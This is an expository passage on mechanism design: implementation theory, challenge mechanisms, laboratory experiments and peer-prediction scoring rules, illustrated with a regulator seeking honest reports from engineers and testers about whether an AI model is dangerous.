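The first woman, as the impostor, would rather see the child cut in half than given to her rival. Under the canonical mechanism, she can ask Solomon to take half a percentage point from her rival's chance and add it to the chance of cutting the child in half. A real mother would not want this, so rule 2 grants her request. The lie is then no longer an equilibrium, because the woman it favours would contradict it.

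The drawback is that Solomon must really be prepared to cut a child in half in one case in a hundred. He can make the chance smaller but not zero. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux object in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (2012) that the unlikely outcome may be very inefficient or unfair. A safety regulator using such a lottery would occasionally allow the release of a model that everyone had correctly reported as dangerous.

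Abreu and Matsushima (1992) designed a version that doesn't depend on agents finding a Nash equilibrium. Each agent only has to discard messages that are worse for her whatever the others do, then discard those that are worse once the others have done the same, and so on. This can take many rounds of reasoning, and critics doubt that real people reason this way. Abreu and Matsushima (1994) used small fines to get the right outcome with certainty, but relied on a weaker standard for discarding messages.

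Another approach achieves the exact outcome but assumes more about how people behave. A principal can implement many rules that are not monotonic if agents never send a message that can only hurt them, or if they report one after another. But *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier proofs that these results survive slight uncertainty among the agents about the state only if the rule is monotonic.

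None of these methods helps with engineers who care only about their bonuses, because even virtual implementation requires some agent to rank some pair of outcomes differently in the two states.

### A slight preference for honesty

Holden and colleagues offer a solution for those engineers. They assume that an agent prefers to tell the truth when her report makes no other difference to her.

Adding this assumption to majority voting is not enough to prevent lying. Suppose the model is dangerous, Ana and Ben say S, and Carol says D. Carol loses nothing by being honest because the other two outvote her. If Ana or Ben told the truth instead, the regulator would restrict the release and whoever switched would lose a bonus of 10. A tiny preference for honesty won't outweigh that loss, so both keep lying.

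The mechanism that Holden and colleagues propose needs only two engineers. Ana's report alone decides whether the regulator restricts the release. Ben's report decides only whether Ana pays a fine, which she does if the two reports differ. Suppose the fine is 12 and honesty is worth 0.01 to Ben. If the model is dangerous, the payoffs are:

| | Ben says D | Ben says S |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says D | Ana 0, Ben 0.01 | Ana −12, Ben 0 |
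| Ana says S | Ana −2, Ben 10.01 | Ana 10, Ben 10 |

Whatever Ana says, Ben is 0.01 better off telling the truth. Ana can work this out, so she expects him to say D and does better by saying D herself. If the model is safe, the same reasoning leads both of them to say S. Telling the truth is the only equilibrium, even if they can choose their reports at random. The regulator doesn't need to know what the release is worth to either of them, as long as the fine is larger than anything Ana could gain by lying.

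The method gets around monotonicity because the engineers no longer care only about outcomes. Ben ranks "a release after I told the truth" above "a release after I lied", and the state determines which report is true. Kartik and Tercieux had already observed that every rule becomes monotonic once rankings cover messages as well as outcomes. In earlier work, Matsushima used lotteries and at least three agents, while Bhaskar Dutta and Sen used a number game like the one in rule 3. Dutta and Sen doubted that a related condition would be enough for two agents, but Holden and colleagues prove that it is. They also extend the method to some groups in which nobody knows everything, provided that the other members' combined information always reveals what any one member knows.

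The mechanism depends on Ben not caring about Ana's fine. Suppose he values each of her dollars at a thousandth of one of his own. If he expects her to say S about a dangerous model, his telling the truth costs her 12 and so costs him 0.012, which is more than honesty is worth to him. He lies too, and the model goes on sale. If honesty were worth 1 to him, he would lie only if he valued her money at more than a twelfth of his own. That seems possible among close colleagues. Ana must also be able to pay the fine.

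### Replacing the number game

Rule 3 of the canonical mechanism has attracted more criticism than the other two. In the version Palfrey presents, agents can name any whole number and the highest one wins. If they have different favourites, this game has no equilibrium, because every loser wishes she had named a higher number. Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 to proofs that eliminate bad equilibria in this way. Such proofs show that a disagreement cannot last, but they do not predict what people would do in one.

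Limiting the numbers to 1, 2 and 3 creates a different problem. Suppose each engineer announces her own favourite outcome and picks her number at random. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning whichever number she picks, so none can gain by changing her message. This is a mixed equilibrium (one in which agents randomise), and it leads to an unrestricted release even if the model is dangerous. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a modified mechanism that eliminates such equilibria, but it again allows unlimited numbers.

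Chen and colleagues replace the number with a question about the agent's own preferences. Each engineer reports her own ranking of the outcomes. Separately, she reports everyone's rankings, which together identify the state. The regulator draws two engineers at random, say Ana and Ben, and compares Ana's report of everyone's rankings with Ben's report of his own.

If the two engineers give the same account and Ben's ranking fits it, the regulator carries out the outcome it wants in that state. If Ben's ranking contradicts Ana's account, he usually gets a test outcome, such as a restriction with a payment of 8, but there is a small chance that the regulator instead runs a lottery chosen to suit the ranking that either Ben or Ana reported. That chance makes it strictly better for each of them to report their ranking honestly whenever there is a dispute. Fines for accounts that don't match those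 rankings then make the original lie unprofitable.

In equilibrium, nobody disputes anything, so the regulator never uses the lotteries or the fines. Chen and colleagues prove that, with money and lotteries, a finite mechanism can implement a rule for two or more agents if and only if the rule is monotonic. Their result covers mixed equilibria and holds under slight uncertainty about the state. The basic version uses fines larger than anything an agent could gain from a different outcome. With three or more agents, the fines can be as small as the regulator likes, provided the rule is monotonic even without payments.

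All this still requires agents to work out an equilibrium. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, design a mechanism for agents who only learn from experience. After each round, an agent calculates what her other messages would have earned, then sends the more profitable ones more often. This kind of learning leads to a correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that allows the agents' choices to be linked. Every such equilibrium of their mechanism gives the right outcome, though the rule must still be monotonic.

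The preprint tests the mechanism in a simulated sale. The price is 6 if both the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation are low, and 10 otherwise. Suppose both report low figures when the seller's cost is really 8. The seller would lose 2 at a price of 6, but can challenge the report by selling half the goods for 3, which loses only 1. A seller whose cost really was 2 would not challenge, since that would cut the profit from 4 to 2. The simulated traders settled on truthful reports after about 200 rounds, compared with 2,500 or more under the mechanism of Chen and colleagues and about 5,000 under a design in the spirit of Abreu and Matsushima. However, the simulations covered only a single state, and the traders learned over many rounds, while an engineer who discovers a dangerous capability will probably report it only once.

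### Why two agents are harder than three

With three engineers, the regulator can see who disagrees with the other two. With only two, if Ana says the model is dangerous and Ben says it is safe, either of them could be lying. To keep both honest, the regulator needs an outcome for this disagreement that Ben likes no better than the restriction if the model is dangerous, and that Ana likes no better than the release if it is safe.

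Fining both of them meets this condition, but it also fines an honest engineer when a colleague lies. Unanimous lying remains an equilibrium, so the regulator still needs a monotonic rule and a way for an engineer to challenge a false account. These problems are manageable if money is available, and the mechanism of Chen and colleagues works for two agents. But Maskin and Sjostrom show that if the agents' preferences are unrestricted, any fully implementable rule for two agents either lets one of them dictate the outcome or sometimes picks an outcome when both would prefer another.

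Penalties on both sides may also be hard to enforce. If a buyer and a seller agree to destroy some goods whenever their reports conflict, both will want to cancel the agreement once their reports do conflict. Both can foresee this, so the threat no longer deters false reports. Maskin and Sjostrom report that such renegotiation can make the two-agent problem significantly harder, but that the general results for three or more agents seem to hold despite it when the agents are dividing goods or money.

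### What collusion does

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent changing their message while the others keep theirs. Suppose the engineers from Maskin's mechanism, for whom a dangerous release is worth 6, agree to say S about a dangerous model. Ana can gain 2 by breaking the agreement and claiming the payment of 8. If her colleagues would shun her for it, and she would give up 3 to avoid that, she keeps the agreement.

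The regulator could raise the payment to 11 to make up for this. But if nobody in the office would in fact shun her, Ana would also prefer 11 to the release of a safe model, which is worth 10 to her. The payment has to be more than 6 plus the cost of breaking ranks, and no more than 10 plus that cost. The regulator therefore has to know the cost to within 4, which is how much the state matters to Ana.

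Binding agreements are more damaging. Economists call an equilibrium strong if no group of agents can make all its members better off by changing their messages together. When the model is dangerous, the three engineers can always send the messages they would have sent about a safe one. Each then gets 6 instead of 0, so no mechanism that simply restricts dangerous models and releases safe ones can withstand an agreement among all three.

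The regulator can prevent this by paying each engineer 8 whenever it restricts a release. As a group, they then prefer restriction if the model is dangerous and release if it is safe. This costs the regulator $24,000 for each dangerous model, whereas under the canonical mechanism the payment was only a possibility. Engineers who can make binding agreements with one another act like a single informed agent, so the regulator has to offer them a menu, as it did with the developer. If they care only about their bonuses, no menu can give them a strict incentive to be honest.

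The honesty mechanism has a similar weakness. Ana and Ben would each gain 10 by agreeing to say S about a dangerous model. Ben would gain only 0.01 more by breaking the agreement and telling the truth, so Ana could get him to keep it with a small payment if she could check what he reported.

Some rules withstand collusion. Maskin and Sjostrom describe economies in which agents divide up goods, where a monotonic rule can survive joint deviations even if the agents trade among themselves afterwards. The rule must never pick an outcome when another would make some agents better off and none worse off. A safety regulator often can't meet that condition, because it protects people who are not among the agents, and the restriction it wants may be bad for all of the agents. The developer may also join the collusion. A restriction costs it $10 million, so it can easily pay each engineer more than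 $8,000 to stay silent.

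## Letting one agent challenge another's report

In the mechanisms of the previous section, agents who know the same fact report it at the same time. A principal can often achieve more by having one agent report the fact and another then decide whether to dispute it. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that when agents can pay each other or a third party, a principal can fully implement almost any rule this way, including rules that are not monotonic.

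### A sale with a right to challenge

Suppose a seller makes a good to order, at no cost. The good turns out to be worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. Both of them can see which, but no court can. They want a contract under which the buyer pays exactly what the good is worth, and they agree on these steps (the numbers are only an illustration):

1. The buyer announces a value of 14 or 10. If it says 14, it buys the good for 14.
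2. If the buyer says 10, the seller can either sell for 10 or challenge.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 20 and gets an offer to buy the good for 12. If it accepts, the seller receives both the 12 and the fine. If it refuses, there is no sale, the seller pays 20 as well, and a third party keeps both fines.

The two parties end up with these amounts:

| | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
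|---|---|---|
| Buyer says 14 | Buyer 0, seller 14 | Buyer −4, seller 14 |
| Buyer says 10, no challenge | Buyer 4, seller 10 | Buyer 0, seller 10 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts | Buyer −18, seller 32 | Buyer −22, seller 32 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | Buyer −20, seller −20 | Buyer −20, seller −20 |

We can predict what they will do by starting at the last step. The buyer has already paid its fine by then, so only the offer matters. It will buy the good for 12 if the good is worth 14, because it gains 2, and refuse if the good is worth 10, because it would lose 2.

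The seller can work this out before deciding whether to challenge. If the buyer reports a value of 10 for a good worth 14, a challenge earns the seller 32 instead of 10. If the good is worth 10, a challenge costs the seller 20, so the seller accepts the report and sells for 10.

The buyer can work this out too. If it tells the truth, it ends up with 0 whether the good is worth 10 or 14. If it lies, it ends up with −18 when the good is worth 14, and with −4 when the good is worth 10 and it says 14. The buyer therefore tells the truth in both cases, and nobody pays a fine.

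### Why the order of moves matters

This rule is not monotonic. The seller cares only about money, and a sale at 10 is at least as attractive to the buyer when the good is worth 14 as when it is worth 10. Monotonicity would therefore require the same price in both cases.

The challenge mechanism has an untruthful Nash equilibrium. Suppose the good is worth 14, the buyer says 10 and plans to refuse any offer, and the seller does not challenge. The seller would lose 20 by challenging, and the buyer is already getting the good for 4 less than it is worth, so neither gains by changing only its own plan. But the buyer would not want to carry out its threat to refuse, because once it had paid the fine, refusing the offer would cost it another 2.

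Economists exclude such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is its best response from every point in the game onwards, including points the agents never expect to reach. Truth-telling is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the sale.

Moore and Repullo generalise the method to any agents whose preferences the principal wants to learn. One agent announces its preferences. If another agent disputes them, the first pays a large fine and chooses between two options. The principal picks the options so that the first agent prefers one if its announcement was true and the other if the challenger is right. The challenger earns a reward if the choice proves it right and pays a fine if not. The principal then repeats this with the next agent. For each agent, only one other agent has to know its preferences. Moore and Repullo's mechanisms for settings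 without money are much more complicated, and they present these to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

The AI developer from the earlier sections could face a test like this. When it was liable for harm, an unrestricted release was worth 10 more to it than a restricted one if the model was safe, and 6 more if it was dangerous. Suppose the developer can get an unrestricted release for free by reporting S, but an engineer who saw the tests may challenge the report. If she does, the developer pays a fine of 5 and chooses between accepting the restriction and paying 8 for an unrestricted release. It will pay the 8 only if the model is safe, so its choice shows whether the engineer was right. The developer therefore reports truthfully if it expects her to challenge only lies. It also keeps the full 10 on a safe model, whereas the menu with a fee of 8 left it with only 2.

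Like the menu, the test fails if a restriction hurts the developer equally in both states. The engineer also needs a reason to challenge. The seller has one because it loses 4 on every lie it lets pass, but an engineer whose bonus depends on the release gains from the developer's lie. The regulator's reward has to outweigh that bonus and anything the developer offers her to stay quiet.

### Fines and second thoughts

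The solution to the sale depends on four premises:

- Both parties reason backwards from the last step, and each trusts the other to do so.
- Both know what the good is worth, and each is almost certain that the other knows it too.
- They cannot agree on new terms once a dispute has started.
- Someone can collect the fines.

If the buyer is sure that the seller will challenge a lie, the fine only has to exceed the 2 that the buyer gains by accepting the offer. If the buyer has doubts, the fine has to be larger. With a fine of 3, lying pays if the buyer puts the chance of a challenge below 80%. With a fine of 20, lying pays only if the buyer puts it below about 18%. But a court may refuse to enforce a penalty several times the value of the dispute, or the buyer may not have the money to pay it.

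The test can fail if the parties can renegotiate and trade after the buyer refuses the offer. Suppose they would split the gain equally. A buyer who values the good at 14 would then refuse the offer of 12, buy the good for 7, and gain 7 instead of 2. The seller would receive 7 but pay the fine of 20, so it would not challenge the buyer's report, and the buyer could safely lie.

Here the parties can solve the problem by lowering the offer to 6. A buyer with the better good then gains 8 by accepting and 7 by refusing, while a buyer with the worse good gains 4 by accepting and 5 by refusing. But they have to know in advance how they would bargain after a refusal. A buyer who could push the price of the better good down to 5 would refuse the offer of 6 as well.

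### Small doubts about the facts

In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) examine what happens if the parties are slightly unsure of the value. They use a similar sale with the same two values, and assume that each party's impression of the good is almost always right.

Suppose a good is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14. The seller misjudges it about once in 100 times and the buyer once in 10,000. A seller who thinks the good is worth 14 is then 99% sure of it. If the buyer says 10 and the seller believes that the buyer is honest, the seller concludes that one of them has made a mistake, and that the mistake is about 100 times more likely to be its own. It is now about 99% sure that the good is worth 10, so it does not challenge.

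A buyer who expects this can report 10 for the better good and save 4. So no equilibrium exists in which the buyer always reports honestly and neither party randomises. Making the mistakes rarer does not help if the buyer's become rare much faster than the seller's. Aghion and colleagues prove that even if the parties can randomise, their behaviour does not approach full honesty as the mistakes disappear. An engineer who knows less about a model than the developer's senior staff would have the same reason to defer to them.

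They also construct an equilibrium in which the buyer always says 10 and the seller never challenges. Here the parties make different kinds of mistakes, so when their impressions conflict, the lower one is almost certainly right. If the seller did challenge, a buyer who thought the good was worth 14 would conclude that the seller had seen a value of 10, and would refuse the offer. This conclusion is strange, since a seller who had seen 10 would have no better reason to challenge than one who had seen 14. But the equilibrium concept allows it because nobody expects a challenge.

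Their general theorem covers any mechanism played in stages with finitely many states and moves. If such a mechanism implements a rule that is not monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubt about the state creates an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that the theorem allows for too many kinds of doubt, since people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. The objection weakens the example in which the buyer always says 10, because that buyer defers to the seller about how much the buyer values the good. It does not restore honesty in the earlier example, where the buyer is already better informed than the seller.

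### Two experiments with challenges

People may fail to play the truthful equilibrium even if they know all the facts. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested this in a laboratory with pairs of buyers and sellers. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who paid 35 after announcing "high" and 10 after announcing "low". The seller could challenge either announcement. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and was then offered the good at a price of 25 after announcing "low" or 75 after announcing "high". If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25 and the good was destroyed.

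When both parties knew the value for certain, the later steps went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements. Buyers accepted over 90% of the offers that followed a lie and refused every offer that followed a truthful announcement. Yet buyers with the better good lied more than 30% of the time.

Lying earned buyers less on average than telling the truth. If sellers challenge 90% of lies and 5% of truthful announcements, a buyer with the better good earns an average of about 24 by lying and 32 by telling the truth. But many buyers feared that the seller would challenge them even if they were honest, which would have cost them 25 and the good. If sellers challenge 90% of lies, a buyer who thinks a truthful announcement has more than about an 18% chance of being challenged can expect to earn more by lying.

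In a further treatment, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers to state their beliefs accurately. Most of the buyers who lied expected to earn more by lying, but so did most of those who told the truth. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from a dislike of lying rather than from the mechanism.

The experimenters ran a simpler version in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of "high", to check whether fear of unjustified challenges was causing the lies. Lying fell dramatically. A rational seller would never have made such a challenge, but the possibility of one had been enough to make honest buyers nervous.

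The experiment also introduced small doubts by giving each party a signal that was right only 90% or 95% of the time. The share of buyers who saw a high signal and announced "low" rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and stayed high as buyers gained experience. Signals that were right 99% of the time led to about as much lying as those that were right 95% of the time. With these imperfect signals, lies remained common even in the simpler version.

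#### Retaliation against justified challenges

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that buyers also retaliate against sellers who challenge them for good reason. An earlier version, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), describes this behaviour in detail. The seller first chose how much costly effort to put into the good, which determined its value. Both parties saw the value, and the buyer then announced a value. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine and was offered the good at a price slightly above the announced value. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid a fine and no trade took place.

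Buyers typically understated the value by a small amount, and sellers seldom challenged them. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused 80% of the offers, even though accepting would have left them with more money. Random mistakes cannot explain this, because buyers making them would also have accepted many offers they should have refused. Two weeks earlier, the participants had filled in a questionnaire about how readily they repay unkindness. Buyers who scored high were significantly more willing to tell small lies, perhaps because they knew they would refuse the offer if challenged.

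In the sale with values of 14 and 10, such a buyer gives up only 2 by refusing, but the seller then pays 20 instead of receiving 32. Letting a lie pass earns the seller 10, so it should challenge only if it thinks the buyer is at least 58% likely to accept. If buyers accepted only 20% of offers, as in the experiment, a challenge would lose the seller 9.6 on average.

Small lies are the hardest to police. The offered price must be above the announced value, so that an honest buyer refuses it, and below the true value, so that a liar accepts it. A liar's gain from accepting is therefore smaller than the lie, and a buyer who told a small lie loses little by retaliating with a refusal. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues chose numbers that made retaliation expensive. In their experiment, a buyer who had lied about the better good had to give up 45 to cost the seller 75, which helps explain why most accepted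 the offer.

Fehr and colleagues tried two changes that standard theory predicted would help. In one treatment, they lowered the price that followed each announcement, which made honesty more attractive. Buyers told fewer small lies and sellers challenged more of them, but buyers still refused many offers. Some buyers overstated the value because they feared that sellers would challenge a truthful announcement. In another treatment, they cut the fine but kept it large enough to deter a selfish buyer. Only 34.5% of announcements were truthful, and buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies.

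Participants disliked the mechanism, and most pairs in the main treatment opted out when they could. Only 35% kept the version with lower prices, and 36% kept the version with smaller fines.

### Mechanisms that hold up better

These failures do not mean that people cannot reason backwards. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) cites experiments in which one person proposes a short list and another picks from it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted behaviour well in those experiments, which had no fines for people to resent.

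Their own mechanism also avoids fines. One agent sets a price for each option, with the prices adding up to zero. The other agent picks an option and pays the first agent its price, or receives money from the first agent if the price is negative. Suppose option A is worth 6 to the first agent and nothing to the second, while option B is worth 10 to the second and nothing to the first. The first agent does best with prices of −5 for A and 5 for B. The second agent then gets 5 from either option, and the first gets 1 from A and 5 from B. In equilibrium the second agent picks B, the option with the higher total value. If the second agent were going to pick A instead, the first could make it prefer B by lowering B's price slightly.

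The mechanism has a narrower use than the challenge because it only finds the option with the highest total value to the participants. It still requires the first agent to know what each option is worth to the second. Ogaku (2025), in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, extends it to insurers who divide up large losses, but still assumes that the participants know each other's valuations and commit to the procedure in advance.

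Fehr and colleagues added retaliation to the theory. They assumed that people will pay to hurt someone who has treated them unkindly, and found that this assumption explained how their buyers and sellers behaved. They then used the revised theory to design a mechanism, which their online appendix calls the Retaliatory-Seller Mechanism. It achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency in the laboratory.

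In the original mechanism, the seller must trust the buyer to act rationally at the last step even after seeing the buyer lie, which a rational buyer would not have done. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that agents begin by believing each other rational. After a surprise, they may believe anything. Under this weaker assumption, a two-stage mechanism in which the agents report simultaneously can fully implement any rule that assigns one outcome to each state.

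They also show that their mechanism withstands small doubts about the state. This protection presumably covers only certain kinds of doubt, since Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues proved that any finite staged mechanism for a non-monotonic rule fails under some small doubts. In the laboratory, the mechanism did well at inducing truth-telling whether or not participants knew the state for certain. It also led two trading partners to invest efficiently before they traded. It beat several earlier mechanisms on honesty and efficiency, and participants were willing to use it when they had the choice.

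## Paying agents for reports that predict other reports

Challenge mechanisms can fail when the parties are slightly unsure of the facts, and people who test AI models are often very unsure. Suppose the regulator hires two testers, Mia and Tom, to examine a new model separately. As before, one model in five is dangerous. Each tester sees a red flag with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous (state D) and 0.1 if it is safe (state S). Neither tester can prove what they saw.

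Mia can use what she sees to estimate the chance that Tom saw a flag. She sees a flag with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and both of them see one with probability 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.136. If Mia sees a flag, the chance that Tom saw one too is 0.136/0.24, or 0.567. If she sees none, the chance that he saw one is 0.104/0.76, or 0.137.

If a payment to Mia depends on Tom's report, its value to her therefore depends on what she has seen. The regulator can use such payments to make her strictly prefer telling the truth, even if she doesn't care whether the model is dangerous. It couldn't do this with the lone developer, to whom every payment was worth the same in both states.

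### Proper scoring rules

The regulator first needs a payment that makes Mia want to reveal what she expects Tom to report. Scoring rules do this for forecasters by basing a forecaster's reward on the probability she stated and what then happened. A scoring rule is proper if she can never raise her expected score by stating a probability she doesn't believe, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers it.

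Let *x* be 1 if Tom reports a flag and 0 if he doesn't, and let *p* be the probability of a flag that Mia states. A reward of 1 − |*x* − *p*| isn't proper, though it looks natural. If Mia believes the probability of a flag is 0.567, she expects a reward of 0.509 for stating 0.567 and 0.567 for stating 1.

The quadratic score, 1 − (*x* − *p*)², fixes this. If Mia's true belief is *q*, her expected score is

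1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

The middle term comes from her uncertainty about Tom, and she can't change it. The last term is what she loses by misstating her belief, and it is zero only if *p* equals *q*.

Two other strictly proper rules are common. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. The spherical score is that probability divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she stated. A strictly proper score stays strictly proper if the designer adds a constant to it or multiplies it by a positive number.

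### Side bets that leave an agent with nothing

Economists first used correlated information to extract more money from buyers. A seller who doesn't know what buyers would pay normally has to leave them an information rent. Cremer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave conditions under which the seller can avoid this rent when each buyer's information bears on the others'. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller at auction can expect as much money as if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay. Their auctions include side bets that make each bidder's payment depend partly on the other bidders' reports.

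*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) has an example that shows how the bets work. Two neighbours are considering a shared project, say a street light, that costs 0.9. Each values it at 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it is worth installing if at least one of them wants it. If their values are independent, no voluntary scheme that covers its costs installs the light every time it is worth installing, because a neighbour who wants the light is tempted to deny it and let the other pay.

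Now suppose each neighbour thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value. The designer installs the light if either neighbour reports wanting it, and charges 1 to each one who does. The designer also makes each neighbour take a bet that wins 1 if their reports match and loses 2 if they differ.

An honest neighbour breaks even on the bet, because 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. A dishonest one loses 1 on average, because 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1. A neighbour who wants the light could deny it and hope that the other pays. This is worth 2/3 on average, which is less than the expected loss of 1 on the bet. Both neighbours therefore tell the truth and gain nothing on average. The designer collects an average of 1, spends 0.6, and keeps the project's entire surplus of 0.4.

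#### The condition on beliefs

The method needs a separate bet for each type of agent, on which that type breaks even on average and every other type loses money. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon set out the standard argument in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019). The designer offers each type a contract that charges its full surplus and adds its bet, scaled up enough to deter every other type. An agent who picks the contract meant for its type keeps no surplus on average.

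Such bets exist if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, a condition called convex independence. The condition would fail if a third type of neighbour thought the other neighbour equally likely to report 1 or 0, because these beliefs lie halfway between those of the first two types. The third type's average cost from any bet would then be halfway between the first two types' average costs, so a bet that cost the third type nothing on average could not cost both of the others something on average.

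According to Lopomo and colleagues, almost all beliefs satisfy the condition if there are at least as many things to bet on as types. They also describe a result by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, who allowed infinitely many types and found that the designer can still take all but an arbitrarily small part of the surplus. With infinitely many types, the designer may be unable to take the whole surplus, even with an infinite menu of bets.

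Getting honest reports requires less than extracting all of the agents' gains. A strictly proper score only requires different types to have different beliefs, so it gives even the third type of neighbour a strict incentive to report its beliefs truthfully. The designer may have to let some types keep a gain, which an auctioneer would mind more than a safety regulator would.

### Peer prediction step by step

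Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a paper they published in its final form in 2005, used proper scoring rules to collect honest reviews of products, papers and proposals. Nobody may ever find out how good these really are, so the organiser has only the reviews to go on. They called their method peer prediction. With the two testers, it works like this:

1. The regulator works out how likely Tom is to report a flag if Mia has seen one (0.567) and if she hasn't (0.137).
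2. Mia and Tom each report "flag" or "no flag" without seeing the other's report.
3. The regulator turns Mia's report into a forecast of Tom's, using the figures from the first step.
4. It scores the forecast against Tom's actual report and pays Mia accordingly. It pays Tom in the same way, using Mia's report.

Mia never has to state a probability. Under the quadratic score, her possible scores are:

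| | Tom reports a flag | Tom reports no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Mia reports a flag | 0.812 | 0.679 |
| Mia reports no flag | 0.255 | 0.981 |

If Mia has seen a flag and expects Tom to be honest, telling the truth earns her an average of 0.567 × 0.812 + 0.433 × 0.679 = 0.754, while staying silent earns her 0.570. If she has seen no flag, telling the truth earns her 0.882 and raising a false alarm earns her 0.697. Tom is in the same position, so each strictly prefers honesty when the other is honest, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

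In both cases, lying lowers the expected score by 0.185, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. The regulator can scale up the score to outweigh other interests. Suppose reporting a flag costs Mia $10,000, perhaps because the developer won't hire her again. If each point of the score pays $1,000, the regulator has to multiply the score by 10/0.185, or about 54, to offset that loss.

A larger multiplier can also pay for effort. Mia expects a score of 0.807 if she skips the test and reports no flag, and 0.851 if she runs the test and reports honestly. Suppose the test costs her $1,000. The 0.044 difference, once multiplied, must then cover both the $1,000 and the average of $2,400 she loses by reporting flags, so the multiplier must rise to about 77.

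Paying testers for agreeing with each other would be simpler, but it can penalise honest reports of rare findings. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a good product pleases 85% of its users and a poor one pleases 45%, and each kind is equally common. A reviewer who has a bad experience still puts the chance that the next reviewer had a good one at 54%, so if the site paid her for agreement, she would report a good experience. The logarithmic score gives her an average of −0.69 for reporting truthfully and −0.75 for lying. It compares the next review with what a bad experience would lead one to expect, so it doesn't penalise her for being in the minority.

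The choice among the three scoring rules seems to matter less. Miller and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment that found essentially no difference in the probabilities people stated under each. In their own calculations for normally distributed information, the logarithmic rule elicits a given level of effort with the least variation in payments. But its penalties have no upper limit, which is a problem when someone reports a very unlikely event.

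### Silence pays better than honesty

Mia's reasoning assumed that Tom was honest. If Tom always reports no flag, she scores 0.981 by doing the same and 0.679 by reporting a flag. Always reporting no flag is therefore also an equilibrium. It earns each tester more than honesty, which averages 0.851, because the score is higher when reports are easier to predict, and a report that never changes is the easiest to predict.

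Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises the reward for silence too. With the multiplier of 54, each tester earns about $53,000 per model by staying silent and about $44,000 by reporting honestly, after subtracting the cost of reporting flags.

The testers don't need a way to enforce their agreement. If Mia breaks it by reporting a flag, she loses about $16,000 in payments on top of the $10,000 that reporting costs her. In Maskin's mechanism, by contrast, an engineer could gain by breaking a pact to hide a danger. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, lists uninformative equilibria that pay at least as well as truthful reporting among the known weaknesses of peer prediction.

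Other payments can make silence less attractive but may reward a different lie. Suppose the regulator pays each tester $20,000 if both report a flag and nothing otherwise. A tester who has seen a flag expects 0.567 × $20,000 ≈ $11,300 from reporting it, which covers the $10,000 cost. One who has seen no flag expects $2,700 from a false alarm, so honesty is again an equilibrium. Under honest reporting, the scheme costs the regulator an average of $2,720 per tester, compared with about $46,000 under the quadratic score. Silence now earns the testers nothing, but if both always report a flag, each gains $10,000 on every model, compared with an average of $320 for honesty.

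With at least three raters, Miller and colleagues can make the payments add up to zero by charging each rater the score of another rater whose score she can't affect. The raters then can't all get more money from these payments by colluding. But if three testers each lose $10,000 by reporting a flag, silence would still save each of them an average of $2,400 per model. The regulator would also have to pay the testers a fixed fee to take part, since they would otherwise lose money on average.

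Miller and colleagues also suggest waiting until the reports are in, then choosing at random whose report to compare with whose. This makes it harder for two raters in a large group to help each other, but it makes no difference if nobody ever flags a model. They also suggest looking for suspicious patterns and calling in an outside expert. Two honest testers would both report no flag on ten models in a row only about 1.5% of the time, so never flagging would soon attract attention. Mia and Tom could avoid this by agreeing to flag every fourth model, whatever they saw.

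### When the testers have different odds in mind

The forecasts of 0.567 and 0.137 depend on a common prior. Suppose Mia thinks that only 15% of models are dangerous, not 20%. After seeing a flag, she puts the chance that Tom saw one at 0.51, so she thinks the regulator's forecast of 0.567 is too high. The multiplier must then be about 74, rather than 54, to cover her cost of 10. If she thinks that fewer than about 6.5% of models are dangerous, her belief after a flag is closer to 0.137 than to 0.567. She then prefers to stay silent even if reporting costs her nothing, and a higher multiplier strengthens that preference.

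A website with millions of past ratings can estimate these probabilities from its records, and most raters may trust the result. Miller and colleagues' example of a harder case is a new research funding programme, where officials and reviewers may have different expectations of the first proposals. Tests for a new kind of dangerous capability have the same problem. Miller and colleagues would ask for raters' own probabilities before the raters examine the product, and use those to calculate the forecasts. Other mechanisms do not need a known prior.

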